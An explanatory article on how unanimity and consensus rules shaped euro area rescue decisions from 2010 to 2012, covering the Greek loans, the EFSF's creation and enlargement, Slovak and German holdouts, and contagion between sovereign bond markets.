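# Unanimity and consensus rules in the euro area crisis, 2010–2012

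## Who could decide what in the euro area when the crisis began?

The euro area crisis was a government debt crisis among the countries that use the euro. It began in late 2009 and was worst between 2010 and 2012. Investors came to doubt that some of these governments, starting with Greece, would repay their debts, and demanded higher and higher interest to keep lending. Greece, Ireland and Portugal came to depend on rescue loans. The other euro governments supplied much of the rescue money, and every one of them had to agree to most of it.

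Sixteen countries shared the euro in 2010: Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. Estonia joined in January 2011. All of them belonged to the European Union (EU), which then had 27 members. The euro countries had one central bank, the European Central Bank (ECB) in Frankfurt, and one interest rate policy, but no common treasury. Each government raised its own taxes, wrote its own budget and borrowed in its own name, and no fund existed to rescue a euro member that ran out of money. Gloggnitzer and Lindner (2011), writing from the Austrian central bank, observed in *Economic Governance Reform and Financial Stabilization in the EU* that the EU treaty in force contained no instruments for stabilising the euro area's finances.

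### Bonds, yields and spreads

A government bond is a loan that investors can trade. The state borrows money, pays interest each year and repays the full sum on a fixed date. Until then, the holder can sell the bond at whatever price a buyer will pay.

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, and it rises when the price falls. Someone who spends €100 on a bond that will pay €104 a year from now earns 4%. If worried holders sell and the price drops to €97, the next buyer earns a little over 7%, and the government will have to offer roughly that much on new bonds.

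The spread is the gap between the yield on a country's bonds and the yield on Germany's, which investors treated as the safest in the euro area. They measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a country that pays 6% while Germany pays 3% has a spread of 300 basis points.

Governments usually repay maturing bonds by selling new ones, which is called refinancing. When yields jump, the interest on existing bonds stays the same, but every new bond costs the government more. A government that cannot find buyers may be unable to repay a large bond when it matures, and Greece could not print euros to cover the gap. By the end of January 2010, the yield on Greek ten-year bonds was far above 6% and at times exceeded 7%, according to *The transformation of the euro* (Borger 2018), a legal study of the crisis. Every rescue had to come in time to repay the bonds that were about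 to mature.

### What the treaties allowed

The legal limits came mainly from three articles of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, one of the EU's two main treaties.

Under Article 125, the no-bailout clause, neither the EU nor any member state may "be liable for or assume the commitments" of another member's government. The clause was meant to keep budgets in order. Gloggnitzer and Lindner explain that a government has less reason to avoid overspending if it expects its neighbours to share the consequences. Borger describes the original bargain as "negative solidarity", in which each country helped the others by looking after its own finances rather than paying for theirs.

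Article 125 left some room for lending, because it does not mention loans, and making a neighbour a new loan that it must repay is different from taking over its debt. But in early 2010 nobody could be sure that judges would accept the distinction. Germany's constitutional court had approved the country's entry into the euro on condition that the currency union be a community of stability. According to Borger, Chancellor Angela Merkel feared that the court would strike down a Greek rescue. Opponents of the first rescue fund did go to court in Germany, Estonia and Ireland, but they lost each time, according to a history by the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the permanent fund that opened in 2012.

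Article 123 bars the ECB and the national central banks from giving a government an overdraft or any other credit, and from buying bonds directly from it. Article 18 of the ECB's own charter, EUR-Lex's *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (2016), however, lets the bank buy and sell securities in the financial markets. So the ECB could not buy a bond from the Greek treasury, but it could buy the same bond from a commercial bank that already owned it. It was unclear how much the ECB could buy this way before the purchases amounted to a loan to the state, and lawyers were still arguing about this after its 2012 pledge.

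Article 122, the exceptional-circumstances clause, allows the EU to give financial assistance to a member in difficulties caused by natural disasters or "exceptional occurrences beyond its control". Mańko (2025) recounts in *Legal bases in Article 122 TFEU* that the drafters of the 1992 Maastricht Treaty, which created the currency union, meant the clause as a counterweight to the no-bailout clause. Their version required unanimity except after natural disasters. By 2010 a qualified majority, a threshold well above one half, was enough.

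This clause offered only a limited way around the veto, because the money has to come from the EU budget, which is small next to the debts of a member state. It was also debatable whether debts that a government had run up itself were "beyond its control". The Council, in which ministers from all the member states vote, first used the clause for a rescue in May 2010. It argued in *Council Regulation (EU) No 407/2010* (2010) that a serious deterioration in the international financial environment could cause such difficulties. The resulting fund, which could be approved by majority vote, accounted for about €60 billion of a €500 billion package, or about an eighth. The other €440 billion had to come from the euro governments, through a new company in Luxembourg, the European Financial Stability Facility (EFSF).

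### The decision rules

The European Council is the meeting of presidents and prime ministers. The Council is a separate body of ministers that passes EU law, usually together with the European Parliament. The Eurogroup is the informal gathering of euro area finance ministers, where the lending governments took their joint decisions. The leaders of the euro countries had also met on their own at euro summits since October 2008. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted proposals and negotiated terms with borrowers but had no vote on the loans.

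| Who decided | Rule in 2010 | What it covered | Could one country block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders at summits | Consensus | Political direction, but no laws | Yes, by objecting |
| Ministers in the Council | Qualified majority | Some EU law, including aid from the EU budget | No |
| Euro governments as lenders | Unanimity | Loans to Greece; EFSF loans and payments | Yes, by voting against |
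| National parliaments | Ratification under each country's constitution | New agreements, loans and guarantees, where national law required it | It depended on the agreement |
| ECB Governing Council | Simple majority, one vote per member | Monetary policy, including bond purchases in the market | No |

Until late 2014, the Council calculated qualified majorities using weighted votes. The largest states, including Germany, had 29 votes each and Malta had 3, and a measure needed at least 255 votes in favour (*Transitional Provisions according to Protocol No 36*). The votes totalled 345, so a blocking minority, a group large enough to stop a measure, needed 91 on votes alone, far more than any single country had. On a Commission proposal, the votes in favour also had to come from a majority of member states. Under *Protocol (No 36) on Transitional Provisions*, any member could ask for a check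 that those states represented at least 62% of the EU's population.

Lending between governments worked differently, because the money belonged to the states. The EFSF's members set its rules in a contract they signed in June 2010, the *EFSF Framework Agreement* (Irish Statute Book). The guarantors, the states that promised to repay the fund's creditors if a borrower did not, had to approve each loan and its budget and reform terms (the conditionality) unanimously. Before every payment after the first, the Commission reported on whether the borrower had kept to those terms, and the guarantors had to agree unanimously again, so each guarantor had several chances to block a single rescue. Lesser matters, such as the details of issuing debt or the handling of a breach by a borrower, needed only a majority of guarantors with two-thirds of the guarantees.

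Ratification is a separate step in which each state approves an agreement under its own constitution, usually through its parliament. When finance ministers unanimously activated the Greek loans in May 2010, the Eurogroup (2010) noted that some countries still needed parliamentary approval before the first payment. Ireland's finance minister signed the EFSF agreement on 10 June, and the Irish law approving it is dated 3 July (Law Reform Commission, *European Financial Stability Facility Act 2010*, 2010).

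Some measures could go ahead without ratification by every state. Slovakia refused to lend Greece its €816 million share in the summer of 2010, and the loans to Greece went ahead without it. The EFSF guarantees could start once states with 90% of the total, not counting Greece, had completed their national procedures. Given the shares listed in the agreement, only Germany, France, Italy and Spain could each have delayed the start alone. But any later change to the EFSF agreement, or any increase in the guarantees, needed the consent of all the guarantors, so Slovakia, with 1% of the guarantees, had the same power to refuse as Germany, with 27%.

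The ECB made its decisions outside this system. Its Governing Council consisted of the six members of its Executive Board and the governors of the national central banks, which made 22 people in 2010 and 23 from 2011. Under Article 10 of the statute (EUR-Lex), each member has one vote, so the heads of the German and Maltese central banks had equal votes. A simple majority decides, and the President breaks a tie. Votes are weighted by each country's share of the bank's capital only on a few subjects, such as the distribution of profits. Governors were supposed to start taking turns to vote as the council grew, but the ECB (2008) had postponed this until there were more than 18 governors, so every member kept a vote throughout the crisis years. Members may not take instructions from any government, and no parliament has to ratify their decisions. Gloggnitzer and Lindner judged that this structure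 let the ECB act very quickly in a crisis compared with the Eurogroup.

### Consensus and unanimity

Unanimity and consensus are different procedures, though people often use the words interchangeably because one determined opponent can block a decision under either. Under Article 15 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2016), the European Council decides by consensus unless the treaties provide otherwise. Consensus differs from unanimity in that there is no formal vote, according to Max-EuP 2012's *Council and the European Council*, an encyclopedia entry on EU law. The leaders talk until nobody objects.

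Under unanimity, any one member can block a decision by voting against it, but an abstention does not block it, according to the Council of the EU's *Unanimity* page. The EFSF agreement also ignored abstentions and absences, provided that a majority of the guarantors entitled to vote, with two-thirds of the guarantees, were present. A government that disliked a loan but did not want to block it could therefore abstain or stay away.

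Leaders at a summit could settle a political deal, but the European Council could not legislate or lend money. Other bodies had to turn the deal into a contract, a regulation or a national law, each under its own decision rules. For example, in their statement of 25 March 2010, which ForexLive published in full, euro area leaders said they were ready to lend to Greece as a last resort, but that any payment would require a further decision "by unanimity". Greece had not yet asked for help, and the statement did not activate any lending.

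### Why the creditor states wanted a veto

The creditor states, such as Germany, the Netherlands and Finland, were the euro countries that lent or guaranteed rescue money without needing any themselves. The European Stability Mechanism history describes the fund as "unthinkable" for them without a veto.

Part of the reason is the size of the guarantees for the EFSF, which came to €119.4 billion for Germany and €7.9 billion for Finland. These commitments were irrevocable, so a government that wanted to control how the fund used its guarantee had to do so before each loan. It also had to defend the decision to voters who had heard for years that the no-bailout clause made a rescue impossible. Many Germans thought the Greeks were to blame for their own troubles.

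The creditors were also outnumbered. Klaus Regling, who ran the EFSF, recalled that five or six countries were cautious and about twelve wanted to be more generous. Under majority voting with one vote per country, the states most likely to need loans, or least worried about making them, could have committed the other countries' taxpayers.

This is a strong argument against a simple majority, but a weaker one for full unanimity. Germany, the Netherlands and Finland together had just over a third of the EFSF guarantees. If loans had required approval from states holding two-thirds of the guarantees, those three could have blocked a loan together, but Finland could not have done so alone. Unanimity in 2010 protected each creditor separately, including against the other creditors. The governments later moved some way towards a threshold when they gave the ESM an emergency vote requiring 85%.

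Unanimity also gave creditor countries more power over the conditions attached to loans. If the members decided nothing, no loan went out. A creditor that refused kept its money, at least for the moment, while the borrower had to repay its next maturing bond without help. The creditor would suffer too if the panic spread, but the borrower would normally suffer first, and both sides knew that when they negotiated the terms.

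Countries in distress saw the unanimity rule as the EFSF's main drawback, since one refusal could delay or block help. The creditors had also insisted that loans be a last resort, available only when a government could no longer borrow enough in the markets. Marco Buti, then the Commission's most senior economic official, told the European Stability Mechanism that in practice this meant "procrastinating until you were staring into the abyss".

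## How long did the rescue decisions take, and who held them up?

Between 2010 and early 2012 the euro governments took four large joint decisions about rescue money. They lent to Greece, created the EFSF, enlarged it, and then tried to stretch its money further through two investment vehicles. For each decision, the dates that matter are the day leaders or ministers announced a deal and the day the money or new powers became available. Most of the decisions also had a holdout, a member that withholds consent because it objects to the decision itself or because it wants a concession.

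### The Greek loans, February to May 2010

On 11 February 2010, the EU's leaders first promised that the euro countries would take "determined and coordinated action, if needed" to protect the stability of the euro area (European Council, *Statement by the Heads of State or Government of the European Union*, 2010). They added that Greece had not asked for money. They gave no amount and did not say who would lend, and The Washington Times (2010) reported that markets appeared disappointed.

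The Greek government had been seeking more than this for some time. The ESM's history *Safeguarding the Euro in Times of Crisis* (2019) draws on interviews with the people involved. In it, the Greek finance minister, George Papaconstantinou, recalls that at their first meeting, in late 2009, his German counterpart, Wolfgang Schäuble, told him there was no "Plan B" and Greece would have to manage alone. In January 2010 Papaconstantinou and his prime minister, George Papandreou, met Dominique Strauss-Kahn, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), in a kitchen at the World Economic Forum in Davos so that nobody would notice. By Papaconstantinou's account, Strauss-Kahn promised to help persuade the other Europeans.

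Detailed work on a loan began in March, when Maarten Verwey, then at the Dutch finance ministry, took charge of a group of experts from national finance ministries. They designed a bundle of 15 loans, one from each of the other euro countries, which the Commission would manage. On 25 March the leaders said they were ready to lend on this basis.

Germany, where Merkel feared a defeat in the constitutional court, was the main holdout, and the terms addressed several of the reluctant lenders' worries. Greece could borrow only as a last resort, the IMF had to provide a substantial part of the money, and the interest rate could not include a subsidy. To meet the last condition, the finance ministers agreed on 11 April that Greece would pay the three-month interbank lending rate plus three percentage points, rising to four points after three years, and a further half a point for costs. The ESM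 now considers these charges counterproductive. Greece could not repair its finances while paying so much more than stable countries did, and the lenders cut the rates several times as its recession deepened.

The plan was ready by mid-April, but Greece had not applied. It asked for talks on 15 April. A week later the EU's statistical office raised its estimate of Greece's 2009 deficit to 13.6% of national income. The yield on Greek ten-year bonds averaged 7.8% in April. Papandreou requested the money on 23 April. On 2 May the Eurogroup approved €80 billion, of which Germany would lend up to €22 billion, and the IMF added €30 billion.

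National approvals took another five days. Verwey recalled that the last one arrived on 7 May, although Slovakia had put off its decision until after an election in June. Also on 7 May, the euro area leaders promised Greece a first payment before 19 May (Agence Europe, *Statement of the Heads of State or Government of the euro area*, 2010).

About 96 days passed from the February promise to that payment, 71 of them before Greece applied. The ministers then took nine days to agree, the parliaments took another five, and the payment was due within 11 days or so after that. An early application had little chance of success because the loans were only a last resort, so the 71 days do not show that Greece was in no hurry. The ministers' nine days look quick partly because Verwey's group had been preparing the loan since March.

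### The weekend of 7–10 May 2010

The Greek loans had calmed investors for only a few days. On Friday 7 May, as the last approval came in, the euro area leaders met in Brussels. Jean-Claude Trichet, the President of the ECB, told them that several countries, not only Greece, were in danger. According to *The €750 billion weekend*, a chapter of the ESM's history, the leaders resisted at first but had agreed by the end of the evening. They asked the Commission to propose a "European stabilisation mechanism", which finance ministers would consider on Sunday. They wanted an answer before the Asian markets opened on Monday.

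They did not say what the mechanism should be. Olli Rehn, the EU commissioner for economic affairs, recalled that France and Germany seemed to have reached some understanding about its size, but that his team could not find out what it was. Benjamin Angel, a Commission official, wrote the first draft between two and six on Saturday morning. On Sunday the commissioners were still discussing the proposal while the finance ministers, none of whom had seen the text, waited for it across the street.

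The proposal had two parts. Under the first, which the ministers accepted, the Commission could borrow about €60 billion against the unused room in the EU budget and lend the money on. Under the second, the Commission would borrow much larger sums with guarantees from the member states. Rehn wanted these guarantees to be "joint and several", so that a creditor could demand the full amount from any one guarantor if the others failed to pay. He later acknowledged that this would have created a form of eurobond, a debt that the euro countries owe in common. Germany and several other creditor states would not accept it.

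Germany proposed more government-to-government loans like those for Greece. Other countries refused because the Greek arrangement had been cumbersome. The Commission then suggested that governments guarantee the Commission's borrowing through a separate agreement among themselves, and Germany rejected that too. Rehn offered to let each country choose between a guarantee and a direct loan, but this did not win enough support either. Each side could block the other's plan because every government had to agree.

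Schäuble fell ill on the flight and went to hospital, so his deputy, Jörg Asmussen, stalled until Germany's interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, could fly in. When Verwey asked Asmussen what the real difficulty was, he learned that Germany did not object to guarantees as such, but did not want to guarantee the Commission, which would gain power at the expense of the member states. Angel similarly recalls that the Germans doubted the Commission would enforce strict terms on borrowers. A dispute over who would control the fund therefore blocked it before the ministers had even settled its size.

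After midnight Rehn called Verwey and a few Commission staff into a room to look for a way out. Verwey suggested a special purpose vehicle, a company set up for one limited task. The euro governments would own the company and each guarantee a fixed share of the bonds it sold. The company would lend out the proceeds. The Commission officials liked the idea but thought the Germans would be more receptive if it came from someone else, so Verwey took it to the German delegation, and de Maizière accepted it.

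The company, which became the EFSF, gave Germany most of what it wanted. The Commission would not control it, it would expire after three years, and no country would be liable for all of its debts. The weaker euro countries also stood to benefit, because guaranteeing the fund's bonds did less damage to their budget and debt figures than lending directly to another euro country, and they might need the fund themselves one day.

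The ministers chose the amount with much less argument. Thomas Wieser, who chaired the committee of senior officials that prepared their meetings, thought €200 billion would be enough. He expected some governments to bargain him down by half, so he asked for €400 billion, and to his surprise nobody objected. The €60 billion from the EU budget brought the total to €460 billion, so the negotiators raised the EFSF's limit to €440 billion to reach a round €500 billion.

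In the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions of the Extraordinary Economic and Financial Affairs Council* (2010), the ministers also wrote that they expected the IMF to contribute at least half as much as the Europeans. That meant at least €250 billion on top of the Europeans' €500 billion, so the package became known as €750 billion. The IMF never publicly committed itself to the €250 billion.

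The whole commitment took about three days, under the same unanimity rule that applied to every other loan between the euro governments. The difference was that ministers were trying to finish before Asian markets opened. On Sunday night Christine Lagarde, the French finance minister, was watching for the opening in Sydney and then in Tokyo, and she asked her colleagues to stay at least another half hour. John Lipsky, then second in command at the IMF, recalled that the announcement came only after Asian trading had begun, so the ministers narrowly missed their deadline. But they had stayed in the room because of it, and the US president had telephoned both the French and German leaders during the night to press for a deal.

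The ministers also faced a shared deadline. Earlier in the spring, failing to reach a decision would have hurt Greece first. On 9 May, the ministers expected that failure would set off a panic across the euro area the next morning. Germany could still refuse a particular design, and did so several times that night, but refusing every design would have hurt Germany too.

After three days, however, the ministers had promised a fund but did not yet have a working one. They set it up as a company in Luxembourg on 7 June, and the governments then had to sign its contract and confirm their guarantees. Italy's confirmation took the total past the required 90% on 4 August, 86 days after the deal, and the EFSF (2010) announced that day that it could start to borrow. The wait did little harm, because the ECB had begun buying bonds on 10 May and no country asked the fund for money until Ireland did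 in November. The EFSF sold its first bond, for €5 billion, on 25 January 2011.

### Slovakia leaves the Greek loans

During those 86 days the Slovak government changed. The outgoing prime minister, Robert Fico, had pledged Slovakia's share of both the Greek loans and the EFSF. The parties that won the June 2010 election had campaigned against lending to Greece, and their prime minister, Iveta Radičová, took office in July.

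Slovakia objected that the burden was unfair. It was the poorest country in the euro area, with national income per head of €11,900 against €21,500 in Greece, and it had kept its public debt low. The governments had divided the Greek loans according to each country's share of the ECB's capital. *Slovakia will not contribute to the loan for Greece* (2010), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, puts Slovakia's €816 million share at 1.29% of its annual national income, the highest proportion of any country, compared with 0.93% for Germany and 0.57% for Luxembourg. Per inhabitant, though, Slovakia's share was the lowest, at €151 against €272 for Germany.

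Radičová and her finance minister, Ivan Mikloš, travelled to Brussels on 13 July to ask for better terms for Slovakia's part in the EFSF. *Slovakia backs eurozone plan, rejects Greek bailout* (Balogová, 2010) reports that they were told the terms were no longer negotiable. Mikloš signed the EFSF agreement anyway two days later. Slovakia was the last euro country to approve it, the EFSF (2010) noted. But Slovakia had made its support for the new fund conditional on staying out of the loans to Greece.

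On 11 August the Slovak parliament voted on the Greek loan and the EFSF. Only two members supported the loan, while 69 voted against it and 13 abstained. Of the 142 members present for the EFSF vote, 140 were in favour, although Slovakia's guarantee of about €4.4 billion was more than five times as large as the loan they had just rejected. DW's *Stern words for Slovakia* (2010) reported that a spokesman for Rehn found this surprising, since the two commitments rested on the same principle. But Slovakia would have had to lend the €816 million in cash, whereas a guarantee costs nothing unless a borrower fails to repay.

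Rehn called Slovakia's refusal a breach of solidarity, but the other governments had no formal way to punish it. They also did not need Slovakia's money. OSW expected the remaining lenders to take over its share, but they reduced the total instead. The ESM puts the reduction at €2.7 billion, including the shares of Ireland and Portugal, which stopped lending when they needed rescues themselves.

Slovakia was also late in approving the EFSF, and again the delay made no difference. The fund had been open for a week when the Slovak parliament voted. When the government formally confirmed its approval at the end of September, the EFSF (2010) reported that 14 of the 16 members had done so and that Belgium and Slovenia had not. Slovakia, Belgium and Slovenia had all completed the formalities by early December, and the EFSF said in a later notice that the delays had not affected its work. As long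 as the agreement could start without every member, a small holdout could save itself money but could not delay the others.

### Enlarging the fund in 2011

The EFSF could lend less than the €440 billion that governments had guaranteed. To reassure investors, each government had agreed to guarantee 120% of its share of what the fund borrowed, so that the fund could repay its bondholders even if some guarantors did not pay. This limited the fund's borrowing to about €367 billion, and it also held back part of each loan as a cash reserve.

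Leaders agreed to fix this on 11 March 2011. By 20 June the finance ministers had finished the legal text, which raised the guarantees to €780 billion and the extra cover to up to 165%, according to Agence Europe's *European rescue fund* (2011). At a summit on 21 July, the leaders decided to let the EFSF also buy government bonds in the market, offer help to a country before it was in serious trouble, and lend governments money to strengthen their banks.

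The EFSF's larger lending capacity and new powers both required changes to the EFSF agreement. The 90% rule of 2010 did not apply to changes, so all 17 euro countries had to ratify them. They finished on 13 October 2011, 84 days after the July summit and 216 days after the leaders had first agreed to increase the lending capacity.

#### Germany

Germany's constitutional court had to rule first. On 7 September the judges rejected three complaints against the Greek loans and the rescue fund (Federal Constitutional Court, *Constitutional complaints lodged against aid measures for Greece*, 2011). They also held that the government normally needed the approval of parliament's budget committee before granting aid. The ruling removed one obstacle to the fund's enlargement, but Breidthardt pointed out in *German court gives MPs bigger say in euro bailouts* (2011) that it could slow down later rescues.

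The Bundestag, the chamber of parliament that votes on such guarantees, approved the enlargement on 29 September by 523 votes to 85, with three abstentions. Approval was never much in doubt because most of the opposition supported the plan. According to DW's *Crunch time* (2011), the uncertainty was over whether Merkel would get 311 votes from her own coalition, and she did.

The Bundestag had also planned to let a panel of nine members exercise its rights over the EFSF, which would have been quicker than a vote of the whole chamber. On 27 October, the Federal Constitutional Court suspended this plan (*Temporary injunction regarding the euro rescue package*, 2011). Parliament therefore increasingly controlled Germany's veto in the EFSF, and the finance minister could not give it up alone during a late-night negotiation.

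#### Finland

In Finland the resistance came from voters. The True Finns, a party opposed to the rescues, won 19% of the vote in the spring 2011 parliamentary election. The new coalition government announced that it would agree to future rescues only if the borrower gave Finland collateral, assets that Finland could keep if the loan was not repaid. *Meeting at the opera*, another chapter of the ESM's history, explains why this worried the other governments. Collateral would cost the borrower extra, and if more creditor states demanded it, that cost could cancel out much of the help the rescue was meant to provide.

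Slovakia had asked to contribute nothing to the Greek loans, and the other lenders could easily afford to let it drop out. Finland, by contrast, was willing to contribute but wanted better protection than the other lenders, and it could use its veto over each new loan to insist on it.

#### Slovakia

The day after the Bundestag vote, six countries still had to ratify, according to European Sources Online's *German parliament approves EFSF boost* (2011), and observers saw Slovakia as the biggest obstacle. Radičová's government now supported the fund. Three of the four parties in her coalition regarded the enlargement as a necessary obligation of using the euro. The fourth, Freedom and Solidarity (SaS), held 21 of the 150 seats in parliament and refused to vote for it. Its leader, Richard Sulík, objected to using taxpayers' money to save governments and banks from their own mistakes. The party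 also argued that a poor country should not pay the debts of richer ones.

Fico's party, Smer, now in opposition, said it agreed with the enlargement. It could have supplied the missing votes, but in return it wanted the government to reshuffle or resign (Santa and Lopatka, 2011, *Slovak parliament rejects euro rescue fund in first vote*, Reuters). The enlargement therefore stalled even though most members of parliament belonged to parties that supported it. A poll published on 10 October found almost half of Slovaks in favour and 36% against.

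According to *Coalition splits, government falls* (Balogová, 2011), Radičová tried to win SaS over by offering it a veto over individual EFSF loans and a free choice on whether to approve the ESM, the planned permanent fund. Because every guarantor had to approve each loan, the veto would have let a party with 21 seats in the Slovak parliament stop a rescue for any country in the euro area. SaS turned the offer down.

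On 11 October Radičová made the vote a question of confidence in her government, hoping that SaS would not bring down its own coalition. She needed 76 votes and got 55, so the government fell. Nine members voted against, 60 (mostly from Smer) abstained, and the SaS members did not take part.

Smer then demanded an early election in return for its support, and the three other coalition parties agreed to hold one in March 2012. On 13 October the enlargement passed by 114 votes to 30, with three abstentions (DW, 2011). Mikloš said that the concession had been a large one but that he was glad Slovakia was no longer blocking the fund. Radičová's side lost the election.

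The 2011 episode ended differently from the one in 2010. The other euro governments changed nothing in the EFSF agreement to get Slovakia's consent, and the only concession went to a Slovak opposition party. The unanimity rule alone would not have predicted this holdout, because the Slovak government wanted to consent but could not until it found a majority at home.

Slovakia accounts for at most 14 of the 84 days. Even if it had approved the enlargement in August, the fund would have had to wait for the Bundestag, which voted on day 70. The failed Slovak vote itself added two days, since the other 16 countries had all ratified by 11 October. Slovakia's share is less than 14 days if any of the other countries that had not ratified by the end of September would have needed the time anyway. The other 70 days or more went on ordinary procedure in the 17 states, including the German court case.

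Even two days of uncertainty can matter in a financial crisis, and on 11 October nobody knew the delay would be that short. European shares fell that day after four days of gains. The more serious problem was that the enlargement had become outdated. Santa and Lopatka reported that officials were starting to doubt whether the July package would be enough, and were already working on ways to make the fund more powerful before the last parliament had approved the enlargement.

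The 84 days are also a minimum. In a joint statement on 13 October, the presidents of the Commission and the European Council called the enlarged fund "fully operational", but the EFSF itself said it would be ready to use its new powers once all the governments had confirmed their approval in writing. It also still had to finish the detailed rules for using them.

### The October summits and the leverage vehicles

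Leaders met a record 11 times in 2011, by the ESM's count. They held five regular European Council meetings, four summits of the euro countries alone, one extraordinary summit and one informal one. Two of these meetings took place on 23 and 26 October, when a summit of the world's largest economies was due in early November and governments outside the euro area were demanding action.

Leaders wanted to increase the EFSF's capacity without asking for more guarantees, because parliaments had only just approved the last increase and would have been hard to persuade again. France suggested giving the fund a banking licence so that it could borrow from the ECB. Opponents said this would compromise the central bank's independence and break the ban on central bank lending to governments. Some of the bargaining took place at Frankfurt's old opera house, where the leaders had gathered for a ceremony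 to mark Trichet's retirement.

On 26 October they settled on leverage, which means using a small amount of one's own money to attract a larger amount from others. They chose two methods, and the EFSF's *European Sovereign Bond Protection Facility launched* (2012) explains how each was meant to work.

The first method was a kind of insurance, in which the buyer of a new government bond would also receive a certificate protecting 20–30% of the bond's face value. With €100 billion, the EFSF could support the sale of €500 billion of bonds by insuring 20% of each, or about €333 billion by insuring 30%. The second method was an investment fund that would buy government bonds with EFSF and private money. The EFSF would take the first losses, to reduce the risk for private investors. The leaders said the two methods could multiply the EFSF's money by as much as four or five.

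Officials started work at once. On Sunday 30 October the EFSF's managers held a five-hour conference call, with participants in Tokyo and New York, to plan two more companies in Luxembourg. The figures soon looked too optimistic, because the EFSF had already set aside part of its money for Ireland, Portugal and Greece, and investors seemed likely to want the fund to carry more of the risk than the leaders had assumed. In November Regling told finance ministers that doubling or tripling the money was more realistic.

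In December 2011 the leaders promised that the two vehicles would be "rapidly deployed". The insurance scheme was ready on 17 February 2012, 114 days after the October summit, and the investment fund followed soon afterwards. Each could be used only if a government asked for it. Investors had shown interest, according to the ESM, but neither vehicle was ever used, and governments later closed both. No parliament or small state had blocked them. The leaders had reached agreement by choosing measures that required little from the creditor states, but these did not do much to help the countries in trouble.

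The second rescue of Greece was even slower. Leaders began preparing it at the July 2011 summit and returned to it in October, but the euro countries approved it only on 14 March 2012, 237 days after the July summit. This time private investors who held Greek bonds also had to agree to take losses, which took months to negotiate. At the end of October Papandreou also announced a referendum on the rescue, but he cancelled it three days later and resigned in November.

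### Elapsed days

A country's first rescue loan usually moved faster than changes to the rescue fund, even though both needed unanimity. Greece got an answer nine days after it applied in April 2010. Ireland applied on 21 November 2010 and received formal approval 16 days later. Portugal waited 39 days in the spring of 2011, and Spain waited 25 days after asking for help with its banks in June 2012. Cyprus applied on the same day as Spain but had no agreement until the following spring.

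The durations in the table run from the first political agreement to the day money or powers became available. The row for the May weekend includes only the time governments took to make the commitment, and the next row shows how long they took to turn it into a working fund.

| Decision | Start | End | Days | Main holdout | Concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to Greece | 11 February 2010: leaders promise action | Just before 19 May 2010: first payment due | About 96 | Germany | Loans only as a last resort, with IMF money and high interest |
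| €500 billion commitment | 7 May 2010: leaders ask for a proposal | 10 May 2010: ministers announce the package | 3 | Germany | A temporary company outside the Commission's control, with separate liability for each state |
| EFSF opens | 10 May 2010: ministers announce the package | 4 August 2010: fund can borrow | 86 | Slovakia | Slovakia leaves the Greek loans |
| EFSF enlargement | 21 July 2011: summit agreement | 13 October 2011: last ratification | 84 (216 from the first agreement on lending capacity) | SaS, then Smer, in Slovakia | Early Slovak election |
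| Leverage vehicles | 26 October 2011: summit agreement | 17 February 2012: first vehicle ready | 114 | Opponents of a banking licence for the EFSF | Leverage instead of borrowing from the ECB |

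## How did doubt spread from one country's bonds to the next, and did summits calm it?

Governments in trouble still had to refinance their bonds during the weeks and months these decisions took. Investors, meanwhile, could sell Irish or Italian bonds the day they read bad news about Greece. When enough of them did, the problem spread from one country to the next. This contagion is the main reason a slow decision about a small country could become costly for a large one.

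### How distress crossed borders

By 2010, no Western European government had defaulted for about 60 years, and no euro country had ever needed a rescue. Investors' best evidence of what the other euro governments would do about Ireland or Portugal was therefore what they did about Greece. If those governments made bondholders take losses in one country, investors who held another weak country's bonds had a reason to sell, even if nothing had changed in the second country.

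Doubt about Greek bonds seems to have spread to Irish bonds in July 2011. The Commission, the ECB and the IMF sent teams to Dublin from 6 to 14 July to check on the Irish rescue programme. In a joint statement at the end of the visit, they judged that the programme was on track and well financed, but added that tensions in the bond markets had escalated while they were there (IMF 2011). The big news that month was that governments were preparing to make private holders of Greek bonds share the losses. In an earlier report, IMF staff had also attributed Ireland's rising spread partly to events in other crisis countries, along with domestic causes such as slower growth and higher unemployment.

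The rescue loans themselves could frighten bondholders. Bruegel's *The ghost of Deauville*, a column by the economist Ashoka Mody, explains that the first Greek rescue put private creditors behind the official lenders in the queue for repayment without reducing Greece's debt. Suppose a government owes €100 billion and can ultimately repay only €80 billion. If private investors hold all the debt, they lose 20%. Now suppose official lenders provide €40 billion to pay off bonds as they mature, so the government still owes €100 billion. If the official lenders are repaid in full first, only €40 billion is left for the remaining €60 billion of bonds, and the private holders lose a third. Investors who expected Ireland and Portugal to receive similar loans had reason to demand higher yields on those countries' bonds too.

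Official lenders later gave Ireland and Portugal lower interest rates and more time to repay. Mody (2013), in *Sovereign debt and its restructuring framework in the euro area*, argued that this in effect gave private creditors priority over them, but an investor in 2010 could not have counted on that.

Banks spread the trouble further. Mody describes banks and governments in the euro area as "joined at the hip". Banks held large amounts of government debt, often their own government's, so a fall in bond prices weakened them. A weak bank lends less, which slows the economy and reduces tax revenue. It may also need a rescue from the same government whose bonds have lost value.

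Bergman, Hutchison and Jensen (2019), in *European policy and markets*, measured the link between five banks in Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Italy and the governments of those countries. They used the prices of credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults and cost more when investors think default is more likely. The bank's swap price and the government's tended to rise and fall on the same days, clearly so in four of the five cases, and in most cases each also helped to predict the other over the next two days. Some of this could reflect news that hurt both at once, such as a forecast of recession.

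Mink and de Haan studied the shares of 48 European banks in 2010. They found that news of the Greek rescue moved even the shares of banks that held no debt from the troubled countries. Direct losses on Greek bonds cannot explain this, so investors were more likely learning how willing governments were to rescue one another.

Investors also worried about redenomination, the possibility that a country would leave the euro and repay its debts in a new, weaker currency. Once a Greek exit became imaginable, so did exits by other countries. Kataryniuk, Mora-Bajén and Pérez (2021), in *EMU deepening and sovereign debt spreads*, treat this risk as one reason euro area yields diverged.

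### How fear of default can cause default

The economist Paul De Grauwe argued that these fears were especially dangerous inside a currency union. The British government borrows in pounds, and if it runs short, the Bank of England can create more. Holders of British bonds may lose money through inflation or a fall in the pound, but they can be confident of receiving the pounds they are owed. Spain borrows in euros and does not control the central bank that issues them, so it cannot give its bondholders the same guarantee.

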